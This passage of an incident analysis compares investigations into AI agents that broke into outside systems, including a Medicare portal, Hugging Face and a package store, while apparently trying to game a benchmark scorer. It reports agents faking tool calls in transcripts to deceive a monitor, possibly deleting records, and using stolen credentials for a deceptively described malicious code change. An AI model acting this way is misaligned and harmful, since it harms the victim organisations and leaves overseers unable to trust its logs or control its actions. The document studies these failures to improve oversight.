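| False entries | Over 7% of transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked | It looked for larger fakes and found none |
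| Possible deletions | Agents had administrator access to the store by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board | It found failed attempts to edit or delete messages, but could not rule out a successful one |

The first gap would have been the easiest to avoid, because spans record these times. OpenAI evidently had the exact times somewhere, since it retrieved 20 of them, but it told METR that it could not feasibly reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available. Exact times are of little use in a live investigation if they take weeks to retrieve.

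The faked tool calls are more worrying, though METR found only small, obvious tests in which the transcript showed one command while the agent had run another. Agents tried this because they wrongly believed the benchmark's scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. So roughly 90 of the 1,300 transcripts contained at least one false statement about what the agent had done.

OpenAI reviewed past training and evaluation runs and writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, though OpenAI and METR may have looked at different runs or meant different logs. In either case, a resource-side record of the same action would reveal a substituted command that read a different file.

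The possible deletions have a simpler remedy, since regular write-once copies of the store would have let METR check for them.

METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). It used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents missed a large amount of data in an early version of one chart, and another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysing agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

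GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the analysis. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it. Using a different company's model for part of the work and comparing the results would have been a useful check.

### What the agents wanted

Three organisations studied the attack, and their accounts of its purpose differ. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI also describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR, which had access to the agents' written reasoning, found that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

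METR's explanation is the most convincing because, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the secret value that counts as the answer to each task. They still needed a way to submit answers without being disqualified, so information about the scorer was more useful to them than stolen answers.

Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, which would look much the same under either motive. The agents' written reasons don't prove what caused their behaviour either. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. This is like rerunning the refund task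 without the planted sentence, but far more expensive.

### Anthropic's cases

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI named its own models, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also hacked other organisations' websites. Anthropic may have reviewed old runs once it knew what to look for, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare access.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. He also said that Anthropic would notify the Australian authorities of any such activity within days or sooner. The reliability of the search result depends on which runs Anthropic still had and how good its search was. Anthropic could test the search by adding records of staged break-ins to the archive and checking whether the search finds them.

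### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who noticed, and when | Resource-side evidence | Agent-side evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, within 54 days | Blocked requests, by the Prime Minister's account, and a test that confirmed the vulnerability | OpenAI's record of the run | What the portal's logs contained |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, after about two days | Logs from its dataset servers and programming interface | Actions recovered from the sandbox and, later, OpenAI's transcripts | Exact times, and the material nobody deciphered |
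| OpenAI's package store | An OpenAI team, about two weeks after the first message | The store's contents, and alerts about identity and network activity | OpenAI's transcripts | Whether agents deleted or changed entries on 19 July |

Most of the evidence identifying the agents came from the developers' records, even where the victim noticed first. Organisations visited by other people's agents can't replace those records just by improving their own logs. Someone reading the Medicare portal's log could have found an odd request, but the request needed no account or password, so there was no authenticated user to identify.

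For the same reason, the incidents provide little evidence about agent roles, source identities or task IDs. None of the outside systems had issued the agents an identity. A company whose own agent reads the wrong file starts with a much better log than Services Australia or Hugging Face had. The package store is the closest parallel to such a company, and there the shared credential and the decision not to stop the run did more harm than any missing log entry.

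Most of these accounts also come from the companies whose agents caused the incidents. METR's account is a partial exception. METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period METR could study and could redact non-public information, and METR did not check OpenAI's own report. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of its editing decisions. The strongest evidence is the credentials, server address and account that Hugging Face and OpenAI, which have different interests, both found independently.

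Finally, the table can include only cases that somebody found. One of the two outside victims whose cases are well documented noticed the intrusion on its own, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often victims notice. Portals that nobody watches, and developers that delete their transcripts after a month, would produce no cases. OpenAI could provide a better estimate by counting how many of the 100 or more organisations it contacted had already found its agents in their own logs.
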